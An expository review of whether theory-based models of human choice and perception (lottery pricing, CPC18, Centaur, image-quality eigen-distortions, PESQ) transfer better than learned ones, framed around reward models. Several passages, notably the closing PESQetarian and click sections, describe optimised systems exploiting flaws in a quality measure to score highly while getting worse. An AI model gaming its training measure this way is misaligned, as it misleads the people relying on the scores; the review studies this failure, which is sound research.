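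The plain network predicted the costly trips much better but would have been a worse guide to setting fares. In London, it predicted that about 79% of travellers would be more likely to take public transport if the fare rose, so a system designed to maximise predicted ridership would have raised fares.

The penalty helped with both problems, especially on costly trips, where the data were least informative. The benefit depended on which responses were penalised. Feng and colleagues also tried penalising steep responses in either direction, a common way to make networks smoother. With 10,000 Chicago trips, models trained with the versions of that penalty got the direction right 71% to 86% of the time, which was worse than with no penalty.

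A network trained to satisfy the law of demand will score well on a test of that law, so the improvement in its predictions of real choices is stronger evidence. Even so, the direction of a response is easier to predict than its size. A city that wants to know how many passengers it would lose by raising fares still has to try the higher fare on some of its routes.

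## Which models transfer better to new choice problems?

Developers often have to use a preference model in settings where nobody has collected any data. Lotteries are useful for studying this kind of transfer because experimenters in many countries have asked people much the same question about them.

### Putting a price on a lottery

A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure sum they find exactly as good as the lottery. For example, if someone doesn't mind whether they get $30 in hand or an even chance of $100 or nothing, their certainty equivalent for that lottery is $30. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. One of those papers covered 30 countries and supplied 30 of the groups. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers, and every lottery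 has two possible prizes.

The team compared two theories with two general-purpose algorithms. In expected utility theory, each prize has a subjective value, called its utility, and people weight the utilities by their probabilities. For gains, the team used

v(z) = (z^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here z is the prize, and η sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. When η is 0, every dollar counts the same, and as η approaches 1 the curve becomes Fechner's logarithm. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its predicted certainty equivalent y satisfies

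v(y) = p v(z₁) + (1 − p) v(z₂)

With η = 0.5, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25.

Cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work in the 1970s, also bends the probabilities and treats losses separately from gains:

v(y) = w(p) v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) v(z₂)

v(z) = z^α for gains, and −(−z)^β for losses

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The theory has four free parameters, and its value curve is a power law like Stevens's. With α = 1, δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $12 and a 95% chance is worth $82, so people overpay for long shots and underpay for near certainties. KTO, a training method for language models, borrows from this theory.

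The algorithms have no built-in assumptions about money. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups lotteries by features such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, then predicts the average price in each group. Kernel regression bases its prediction on the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

### From one pool to another

Andrews and colleagues first fitted each model to part of a pool and tested it on the rest. The algorithms predicted better than the theories in 38 of the 44 pools, though not by much. They then fitted each model to one whole pool and tested it on every other pool, which gave 1,892 pairs of training and test pools.

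The table's second column gives each model's average error within a pool as a multiple of the random forest's. The third gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of errors across pools, in dollars. For the last column, the team divided each error across pools by the lowest error any of the models could reach when fitted directly to the target pool, then took the 95th percentile.

| Model | Within a pool | Across pools | Multiple of the best possible |
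|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 2.14 |
| Prospect theory, γ only | 1.12 | 2.50 to 15.83 | 2.54 |
| Prospect theory, all four parameters | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 5.33 |

The algorithms' ranges have nearly the same lower ends as the theories' ranges, but their upper ends are about twice as high. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much, and in the worst case its error was almost 33 times that of prospect theory.

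Andrews and colleagues proved that these ranges also work as forecasts. If nothing known in advance sets a new pool apart from the 44, the error falls inside the range with a probability of at least

0.90 × 43/45 = 0.86

where 0.90 is the share of observed errors inside the range, and 43/45 is the share of all pairs among 45 pools that leave out the new one. Since 30 of the pools came from a single project, treating them as 30 separate draws is generous. The team therefore repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one pool, and the algorithms still transferred worse.

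Expected utility was the least accurate model within pools, but it had the smallest multiple in the last column. Prospect theory with one free parameter also predicted choices across pools as well as the version with four, so the extra parameters that improved predictions within a pool barely improved them in the next one.

### New lotteries and new people

Andrews and colleagues use a small example to explain the gap. Suppose the only training data is that people price an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree learns to predict $3. Expected utility theory predicts the same price with an η of about 0.42. (The paper gives 0.64, apparently by mistake, since that value would give a price of $1.46.) The next table shows the results of applying each model to a new group of people or a new lottery.

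| Test | What people answer | Expected utility | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lottery, new people | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| New lottery: 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 | $10.87 | $3 |

The theory and the tree are both off by a dollar when tested on new people. On a new lottery, the theory is off by 13 cents and the tree by $8, because the tree cannot relate one lottery to another.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of lotteries, P(x), changes but the way people respond to any given lottery, P(y | x), stays the same. In model shift, the mix stays the same but people respond to the lotteries differently. Most real transfer involves some of both.

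Andrews and colleagues could test transfer between countries and transfer between lotteries separately in the 30-country data, because people in almost every country had priced the same 28 lotteries. When they fitted the models in one country and tested them in another, the theories and the algorithms had nearly identical ranges of error. When they pooled the countries, fitted the models to one lottery and tested them on another, the theories outperformed the algorithms by more than in the main comparison. This test is extreme, because a forest fitted to a single lottery predicts the same price for every lottery, but the theories also outperformed the algorithms after training on three or five lotteries.

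These results help explain the main comparison, where 870 of the 1,892 pairs come from the 30-country project and so have almost the same lotteries on both sides. The forest did worst when trained on any of three pools that varied the probabilities but not the prizes. Its error then averaged 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times in all other cases.

Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap, mainly because the forest became more consistent, but the theories stayed ahead. The team also changed how it tuned the algorithms for this test, so the additional pools may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

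### How much theory does it take?

The theories seem to have predicted better on new lotteries because they extrapolate sensibly. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the forest had just as much opportunity to overfit when the lotteries stayed the same, and it did no worse than the theories there. Prospect theory isn't very rigid, so rigidity doesn't seem to explain it either. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports a restrictiveness score of 0.28 for prospect theory, on a scale where 0 means that a theory can fit any pattern of prices for two-prize lotteries.

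Sensible extrapolation may not require much theory. Both theories always put a lottery's price between its two prizes and raise the price when a prize goes up, but the algorithms follow neither rule. A random forest can't predict a price higher than the highest one in its training data, and kernel regression's predictions shrink towards zero for lotteries unlike those in its training data. In the example, the tree gave a price of $3 to a lottery that never pays less than $10. Predicting the lottery's average payout, which requires no training data, would have given the correct price of $11.

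A network with those two rules built in might therefore transfer as well as prospect theory does. The travel data also suggest this, since the network that Feng and colleagues trained to follow the law of demand transferred better than the logit model. Andrews and colleagues left hybrid models to later research. Wu (2026) does the same in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation that includes a newer version of the study, and calls the evidence that the algorithms' advantage fails to carry over "suggestive". Liang, who also worked on the study, mentions a similar result for cash-transfer programmes, where structured models led to better policy recommendations in new places, but thinks more research is needed to show how widely this holds.

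The algorithms in this comparison also have far less background knowledge than a modern reward model, which is built on a language model trained on a large amount of text about money and gambling. That language model would probably not predict a price of $3 for a guaranteed $10.

Training a system against a reward model causes what is largely a covariate shift, because the system's outputs change while the people who judge them stay the same. The lottery results are therefore encouraging for structured models, but only on generalisation. Experimenters chose the new lotteries, whereas an optimiser would search for lotteries that the model overprices. With the parameters used earlier (α = 1, δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6), prospect theory values a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million at about $200, although the lottery pays $1 on average. An optimiser that was free to design lotteries would soon find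 this error. The random forest would be harder to exploit in this way, since it can't predict a price above those in its training data.

### When data are scarce

Reward models usually learn from choices between two options, not from prices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes CPC18, an open competition to predict how often people choose one lottery over another. Entrants received data on 210 problems and predicted choices in 60 new ones of the same general kind. Some problems did not state the probabilities, and the people choosing got feedback on their earlier choices.

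The organisers supplied a theory called BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools). According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), BEAST assumes that people value each option by adding up its expected value, some noise, and the average of up to three imagined outcomes. They imagine these outcomes by drawing from the real probabilities, treating all outcomes as equally likely, focusing on the worst outcome, or considering only whether they would win or lose.

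*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, quotes a problem that illustrates this. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise, while machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. A has the higher expected value, $24.65 to $21.10, and pays more in 95% of realistic draws. The other three ways of imagining the outcome favour B, which never loses money and would average $22 to A's $12.50 if all outcomes were equally likely. BEAST therefore predicts that people will split between the two machines.

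Plonsky and colleagues scored each of the 20 entries by how many people you would have to observe for their average choice to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with BEAST's predictions and features based on it | 1 | 23.7 |
| Theory based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry with no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

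The theory-free entry was significantly worse than the winner, but the runner-up was not. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so they came mostly from the theory, with small corrections from the learned part. Accuracy fell when Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's overall predictions or the features based on its separate mechanisms from the model's inputs.

Prospect theory did much less well here than in the pricing study. On the problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, it was worth 7.2 people, while BEAST was worth 15.2. These problems should have favoured prospect theory, because BEAST's main assumptions concern the effects of feedback and because Plonsky and colleagues had fitted prospect theory to this kind of problem. Without any noise, prospect theory was worth less than one person, because it then predicts that everyone will choose the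 option with the higher value, which people never do. Adding a noisy choice rule cut its squared error by 86%. On these data, adding a simple model of the answer stage, h, mattered more than the choice between prospect theory and BEAST.

### Thirteen thousand problems

If unfamiliar lotteries cause the trouble, another solution is to collect judgements on so many that few remain unfamiliar. The team that won CPC18 did this for *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), which introduced a dataset of more than 240,000 judgements on 13,000 problems. *SimBench* reports that the released version, choices13k, contains 14,568 questions answered by 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question has about 17 responses.

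In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used choices13k to test how much structure a network needs. They first constrained networks to follow expected utility or prospect theory, while letting them learn the curves for value and probability from the data. According to Liang, the prospect theory version was slightly more accurate than the expected utility version and beat the usual hand-written formulas. They then relaxed the constraints step by step, and the network with no constraints predicted best. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes their resulting theory as a mixture of older ones, in which the form of a person's strategy depends on details such as the largest and smallest prize. Similarly, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025), a network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 simple two-player games predicted people's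 choices better than the leading theories.

The ranking in CPC18 seems to depend on the amount of data. With 210 problems, a model without theory ranked near the bottom, and with thousands it ranked first. But Peterson and colleagues tested their networks on other problems from choices13k, so the training and test data came from the same website and the same kind of worker.

### Different people, different choices

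In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) checked whether the networks' success carried over to laboratory data. They used choices13k, CPC18 and its predecessor CPC15, in which 446 people at two Israeli universities faced 150 problems. Some networks were pretrained to imitate BEAST on artificial problems before training on human choices. Without pretraining, networks trained on CPC15 overfitted so badly that the team left them out.

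The table shows errors on test problems (mean squared error times 100). An error of 1 means the predicted share of people choosing an option is typically off by 10 percentage points, and an error of 4 means 20 points.

| Model | Trained on | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Network with BEAST pretraining | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
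| Network with BEAST pretraining | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

Every model did much better on the kind of data it was developed on. The network trained on choices13k had far more problems to learn from, but it predicted the laboratory choices worse than BEAST did. BEAST's error on choices13k was almost as large as that of the network trained on laboratory data, so its theory did little to help it transfer.

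Thomas and colleagues suspected that the laboratory and online studies differed more in their participants than in their lotteries. They looked at problems where one lottery is plainly better because it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every possible amount. In the laboratory, the better lottery usually got 84% to 100% of the choices. Online, it got 62% to 97%, as if some workers were guessing. In the *SimBench* example, workers received a tenth of their winnings, so choosing machine A over machine B was worth about 36 cents on average. With so little at stake, some workers may not have read carefully.

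To test this, the team took the network trained on CPC15 and added two numbers. A share q of people guess, and the rest choose like the laboratory participants but with the log-odds multiplied by f, which makes them less decisive. If the laboratory network predicts that a share P will choose an option, the new prediction is

P′ = q/2 + (1 − q) × σ(f × log(P / (1 − P)))

where σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The best fit to choices13k had q = 0.276 and f = 0.62. If 95% of people in the laboratory prefer a lottery, the formula predicts 76% online.

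With this change, the network's error fell from 2.69 to 1.49 on the choices13k training problems and from 2.77 to 1.53 on the test problems. That closes about 70% of the gap to the best network trained on choices13k itself. The team estimated q and f from the new data, so the adjusted network is not a pure case of transfer. But estimating two numbers takes far less data than training a new network, and a developer could do it with a small sample. The adjustment also made predictions for the laboratory worse, as expected if the laboratory participants guessed less.

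This was mostly model shift, and the remedy was a better theory of how people answer rather than of how they value lotteries. The same correction could matter for reward models, which are also trained on the judgments of paid raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rare as one answer gets clearly better, but a rater who is guessing makes them just as often on easy pairs. A standard reward model trained on those mistakes would rate the two answers as closer in quality than they are.

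### Theory with plenty of data

In Thomas and colleagues' table, theory also appears to remain useful when data are plentiful. With choices13k as training data, BEAST pretraining reduced the network's error on other choices13k problems from 1.30 to 1.00, and on CPC18 from 2.38 to 1.56. Some of the improvement on CPC18 probably isn't real transfer, because the version of BEAST used for pretraining reflects laboratory choices, and the network would have absorbed some of that knowledge. The improvement on choices13k is harder to explain this way, since BEAST alone predicted those choices badly.

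Plonsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the hybrid that won CPC18, now called BEAST-GB (for gradient boosting). *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the published version of their study, argues that theory can improve predictions "even in data-rich settings and even when the theory alone falters". It also reports that BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning on large datasets and generalises well across experimental settings. This is the best evidence in risky choice that a hybrid can have both the accuracy of a learned model and some of a theory's ability to transfer. How much a theory helps depends on the theory. In the 2019 analysis, adding prospect theory's predictions to a random forest gave a model worth 7.6 people, while adding BEAST's gave one worth 16.8.

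### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to replace theory with large-scale data. They trained a language model, also called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words so that one model could learn from gambling, memory and reasoning tasks. Developers build reward models in a similar way.

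In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing theories did. It also stayed accurate when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure, or tested it in areas missing from the training data. Smaller models, and language models without the extra training, did so less consistently. A random forest learns about lotteries only from a few thousand prices, whereas Centaur starts with broad knowledge of how people talk and behave. The results suggest that such knowledge can partly substitute for the theories Andrews and colleagues used. It is less certain how much of Centaur's performance counts as transfer, because the underlying language model's training data probably included descriptions of many well-known experiments and their results.

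Critics have mostly objected that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which a first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, which may be rewarded. Some people plan using those odds, and others repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planners and repeaters, but it has no explicit mechanism for planning. Its average log loss on the task is 0.51, so it typically gives a probability of about 0.60 to the option a person chose.

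The lack of a mechanism matters more when a model has to handle a new kind of choice, though a developer who only wants good predictions can accept a model that explains nothing. Anyone can use the expected utility formula to work out the predicted price of an untried lottery with two prizes, and can see that the price will stay between them. A developer has to run Centaur on many such lotteries to learn whether it follows even that rule.

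## Do models of early vision generalise better than generic networks?

In the lottery experiments, researchers chose the new problems by hand. Researchers who study image quality can instead use a model's equations to work out which changes to an image the model predicts will be most and least noticeable, then test those predictions with people.

An image quality measure predicts how bad a distorted copy of an image looks next to the original. It is mainly a model of f, the step from stimulus to sensation. It turns each image into a set of responses and computes the distance between the two sets. Developers usually fit these measures to databases of distorted photographs that people have rated.

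### Twelve parameters against 436,908

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) fitted three very different models to the same ratings. The structured one imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. One of its two channels responds to spots brighter than their surroundings and the other to darker spots. Each channel filters the image, divides the result by the local brightness and then by the local contrast, and finally suppresses negative values. The model has 12 adjustable numbers, six per channel.

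The two divisions are a form of gain control, which turns responses down where there is already a lot of signal. In simplified form,

response = c / (b + m)

where c is the filter's output, m is the average contrast nearby and b is a constant. Suppose b is 0.1 and a smudge produces a c of 0.05. On a blank wall, where m is 0, the response is 0.5. On gravel, where m is 0.4, it is 0.1. People also find the smudge harder to see on gravel, an effect that vision scientists call masking. Physiologists have measured gain control in neurons and psychologists have measured masking in people, so this is validated structure.

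The second model was a generic network with four layers of learned filters and 436,908 parameters. It also rescaled its responses, but by constants that stayed fixed after training, so gravel did not reduce them. The third was VGG16, a larger network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. The team kept its filters unchanged and fitted 13 weights that set how much each layer counted.

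The ratings came from TID2008, a database of 1,700 distorted images made from 25 photographs. On the usual test, predicting ratings for images held out from training, the generic network did slightly better than the other two models. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.86, compared with 0.84 for VGG16 and 0.82 for the LGN model.

### Eigen-distortions

The team then looked at how each model responds to tiny changes. Let u be a pattern of pixel changes with a total size of 1, and add a small amount α of it to an image x. The model's responses move by about

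α √(uᵀJu), with J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x)

If every response has the same amount of Gaussian noise, J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an ideal observer of the responses could detect the change. The model predicts that people will most easily notice a change along the eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue, and least easily notice one along the eigenvector with the smallest. Berardino and colleagues call these eigenvectors eigen-distortions. The predicted threshold for each is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue.

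For an image with two pixels and a model with two responses, x₁ + x₂ and 3(x₁ − x₂), J has 10 on the diagonal and −8 off it. Its eigenvalues are 18, for brightening one pixel while darkening the other, and 2, for brightening both. The model therefore predicts that the second change must be √(18/2) = 3 times as large as the first for people to notice it.

For a real photograph, J is too big to store, so the team repeatedly multiplied random noise by J until only the most visible pattern remained. A similar procedure finds the least visible one.

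Nineteen people took part in the main experiment, which used six photographs. On each trial they saw an original and a distorted version for a second each and said which looked more distorted. After 120 trials per pattern, the team estimated the amount at which a person was right 75% of the time. A model's score was the average of

log(threshold for its least visible pattern / threshold for its most visible pattern)

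A score of 0 means people needed equal amounts of both patterns, and a score of 1 means they needed 2.7 times as much of the supposedly invisible one. Higher is better, because the ratio is largest when the patterns are the ones people actually find hardest and easiest to see.

Berardino and colleagues found that the LGN model scored much higher than either the generic network or the reweighted VGG16. Those two did somewhat worse than single early layers of VGG16 not fitted to ratings. Deeper layers of VGG16 did worse than early ones, because people could easily see many of the changes that barely affected those layers' outputs. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some small changes to the image must leave its outputs almost unchanged.

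### What gain control added

To find out which parts of the LGN model mattered, the team fitted simpler versions to the same ratings.

| Model | Held-out correlation | Predicted visibility better than both fitted networks? |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, no gain control | 0.66 | Weakest of the four LGN versions |
| One channel, brightness gain control | 0.74 | Yes |
| One channel, brightness and contrast gain control | 0.83 | Yes |
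| Full LGN model | 0.82 | Yes |
| Reweighted VGG16 | 0.84 | |
| Generic network | 0.86 | |

The version with only brightness gain control was far behind the generic network on held-out ratings but ahead of it on visibility. Having few parameters to fit can't be the whole explanation, since the reweighted VGG16 had only 13, and the version with no gain control had fewer than the full model. The form of the model seems to have mattered more.

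### Why held-out images missed the difference

The held-out images had the same kinds of distortion as the training images, such as noise, blur and compression. A model can rate all of these correctly and still be badly wrong about a pattern that none of them contains. Testing more images by hand would barely help. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out that covering every combination of moving each of N pixels up or down takes 2^N images. For a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 10³⁰.

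With 1,700 ratings, the generic network had about 257 parameters per rated image, and the data didn't determine its response to most patterns. In the LGN model, the same 12 parameters shape the response to every pattern. This resembles the result with lotteries, where the theories' advantage appeared mainly on lotteries unlike those in the training data.

Eigen-distortions also resemble the changes an optimiser finds, because both come from the measure's own gradients. If people can easily see a change that barely affects the measure's score, a system in training could exploit that blind spot. *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020) likewise treats images optimised against a flawed measure as adversarial examples, which look much worse but still score highly. But like the small attacks on the travel models, eigen-distortions stay close to real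 data, so they don't show whether a measure would remain reliable as a training target.

The experiment has other limits. It used only six photographs, and the networks are small and old by today's standards. The generic network might have done better with more ratings. The models also learned from ratings of mostly obvious distortions but were tested on barely visible ones, so the LGN model may have done better partly because it suited the new task, not just the new patterns. Most importantly, the test measured how visible the distortions were, not which images people preferred. People can notice that a photograph has been sharpened and like it better for that reason.

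### Maximum differentiation competition

Generating test images from the models themselves is an older idea. In a maximum differentiation (MAD) competition, a computer holds one model's score constant and searches for the two images whose scores under a second model differ most. It then swaps the models' roles. If people see a large difference in quality between two images that a model scores equally, that model is wrong.

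Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. In one model, perceived contrast is the difference in brightness, and in the other it is that difference divided by the background's brightness, as Weber's law would suggest. Suppose brightness can range from 5 to 100, and the square starts at 20 on a background of 10.

| Held constant | One extreme | Other extreme | Rival's scores |
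|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 10 | 5, 15 | 90, 100 | 2 and 0.11 |
| Ratio of 1 | 5, 10 | 50, 100 | 5 and 50 |

If people see far more contrast in the first square of the top row than in the second, that one pair of images is enough to show that the difference model fails.

Wang and Simoncelli ran the competition between mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, and SSIM, a popular measure that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images. At moderate and high distortion, they agreed much more about which image was better when the two had equal squared error than when they had equal SSIM scores, so SSIM won. SSIM also had failures, as some of the images it scored equally had very noticeable flaws, and people disagreed about which looked worse.

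Winning such a contest doesn't prove a model right, since both models can share the same weakness. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) presents the method as a way to falsify models, which in principle takes only one counterexample. The generated images can also look so unnatural that they reveal little about ordinary use. A later version, described in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020), avoids this by choosing from existing images. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) extends the approach to object recognition, using images that two networks classify differently.

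### Principal distortions

Eigen-distortions have a weakness as a way to compare models, because two models can agree on the extremes and differ on everything between them. Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, adapted the method to look for changes on which two models disagree. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended it to any number of models. If d(ε) is a model's sensitivity to a change ε, they search for the pair of changes that makes

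log(d(ε₁) / d(ε₂))

vary as much as possible across the models. People then need to judge only those two changes. Comparing 16 models by eigen-distortions takes 32 patterns per photograph. If each round of principal distortions eliminates half the models, it takes eight.

Feather and colleagues tried this on the four LGN versions from 2017. For each version, they scaled the two changes until it predicted that both were equally visible. Both changes were visible for the full model, but for the two intermediate versions, one was obvious and the other invisible. Feather and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier experiment, and the full model did do well again. But the version without gain control also looked close to human vision, although it had been the weakest of the four in 2017. The newer comparison is much weaker evidence because it relies on visual inspection rather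 than measured thresholds. It still gives some reason to doubt that each added biological component improves the model.

The team also compared two object-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured areas and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. This difference remained after both were trained on images with altered textures. But when the team added networks trained on adversarial examples, the principal distortions separated the models by training instead of by architecture. So a network's sensitivities depend on what it is trained on as well as on its architecture.

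### Structure that drifts during training

A more recent comparison gives the structured model more parameters and a harder prediction test. *Parametric PerceptNet* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2024) replaces the free-form filters of a 7.6-million-parameter network with formulas from vision science for brightness, colour, the LGN and the first stage of the visual cortex, leaving 1,062 parameters. Both versions have gain control, so the comparison is between a fixed form of it and a learned one. The table shows correlations with people's ratings.

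| Version | Numbers fitted | TID2008 (training) | TID2013 (same photographs, more distortions) | KADID (new photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 7,598,852 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Structured, all layers fitted | 1,062 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Structured, last layer fitted | 128 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Structured, values from the literature | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The structured version lost less accuracy than the free-form one on new photographs and overtook it, though only by 0.04. Values from the vision literature did not transfer well without some fitting to ratings. Not every formula helped, since fixing the cortical filters tended to improve the correlations but fixing the LGN filters lowered them.

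The fully fitted version started from realistic values but drifted away from them. Its colour channels stopped matching human colour vision, and its brightness curve flattened less than people's does. Fitting only the last layer still almost switched off the colour channels, because few distortions in the database involve colour. A system optimised against that version could probably spoil an image's colours with little effect on its score. Fixing a model's form therefore doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour if the data don't constrain its parameters enough.

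Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, found a similar failure in a model with gain control. The model predicted ratings in a large database well, but got a basic fact about masking wrong. Fine stripes are harder to see on a background of other fine stripes than on broad ones, and the model predicted about the same masking from both backgrounds. They corrected this by hand with a more general form of gain control. The correlation with ratings did not change significantly, so comparing the two models on those ratings would not have revealed the error.

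### Networks that learn masking without being taught

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 quality measures on simple patterns from vision experiments. The table shows how closely some of them followed human sensitivity, where 1 is perfect. LPIPS compares images using features from an object-recognition network, and the two VDP measures are built on models of human vision.

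| Measure | Pattern on plain background | Pattern on similar stripes | Pattern on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| ColorVideoVDP with a transformer network | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The vision-based measures did best on plain backgrounds, but ColorVideoVDP had an unfair advantage there because it uses the same model of human sensitivity that supplied the right answers. On masking, LPIPS matched or beat the vision-based measures without any training on masking data, so developers evidently don't always have to build in gain control.

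The last row shows a risk of hybrids, since adding a transformer, a type of general-purpose network, to ColorVideoVDP ruined its agreement with human vision. A different learned addition did much less harm, with scores of 0.67, 0.73 and 0.73. None of the 34 measures reproduced contrast constancy, the tendency of coarse and fine patterns with the same high contrast to look about equally strong. Hammou and colleagues note that measures with a built-in sensitivity curve tend to apply it at all contrasts, although people's sensitivity varies much less between coarse and fine patterns once they are easy to see. A curve validated on barely visible patterns can therefore be wrong for clearly visible ones.

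*A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer support for structured models. Of three networks with gain control, the one whose structure came most directly from vision science best matched a checklist of ten facts about human vision. However, its designers had built several of those facts into it.

Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, took a different route, with neither human ratings nor a model of the visual system. They trained a network to remove noise from ordinary photographs, and measured the distance between two images by how differently the network errs on noisy versions of each. The theory behind this is that vision has adapted to the statistics of natural scenes. If images followed a simple bell-shaped distribution, the distance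 would be

√(Σ Δᵢ² / σᵢ²)

where Δᵢ is the difference along one independent direction of variation and σᵢ is how much images normally vary in that direction. Unusual changes therefore count for more.

On three standard databases, this measure predicted ratings about as well as the best measures trained on ratings. It did poorly on textures. A variant did well on textures but failed on the other three databases, and Ohayon and colleagues have no general principle for choosing between the variants. They also ran a maximum differentiation competition, minimising each measure's distance from the original image while holding pixel error high. Their measure produced clean-looking images, while established learned measures such as DISTS produced obvious artefacts. They present these results as example images and did not measure how visible the remaining differences were to people.

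## Do perceptual models hold up when systems are optimised against them?

Researchers in speech and image processing have tested quality measures by training systems on them and then asking people to judge the results. They have tested both measures built on models of hearing or vision and measures learned from data.

### A high score for bad sound

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares a degraded recording with the clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it. It first matches the two recordings in loudness and timing, then uses a model of hearing to convert both into something closer to what a listener perceives. It adds up the differences over time and frequency and turns the total into a rating. The International Telecommunication Union made PESQ a standard in 2001 and has since replaced it with POLQA. Most researchers who build systems to remove noise from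 speech still use PESQ.

De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network several times with different goals. They trained one version to minimise the squared difference from the clean waveform, a goal that uses no knowledge of hearing. They trained another, which they named the PESQetarian, to maximise a copy of PESQ, slightly modified to allow training by gradients. The table compares the results on several measures. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings without access to the clean original, and the last column comes from speech recognition software.

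| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian, a speech-enhancement network trained to maximise PESQ, scored 3.82, which would have counted as a leading result on this standard set of recordings. In one of de Oliveira and colleagues' published examples, its output scored 4.55, close to the clean original's 4.64. But the network had added high-pitched noises, and when ten audio experts rated ten of the recordings, they ranked its output last, below the noisy recordings it was supposed to improve. They preferred the output of a network trained on squared error, so in this case a measure with no model of hearing was the better training target.

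### The click

De Oliveira and colleagues also trained a network to raise PESQ while distorting the waveform as much as possible. The network put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then added a click without the network by replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with a large number (typically 666). This raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

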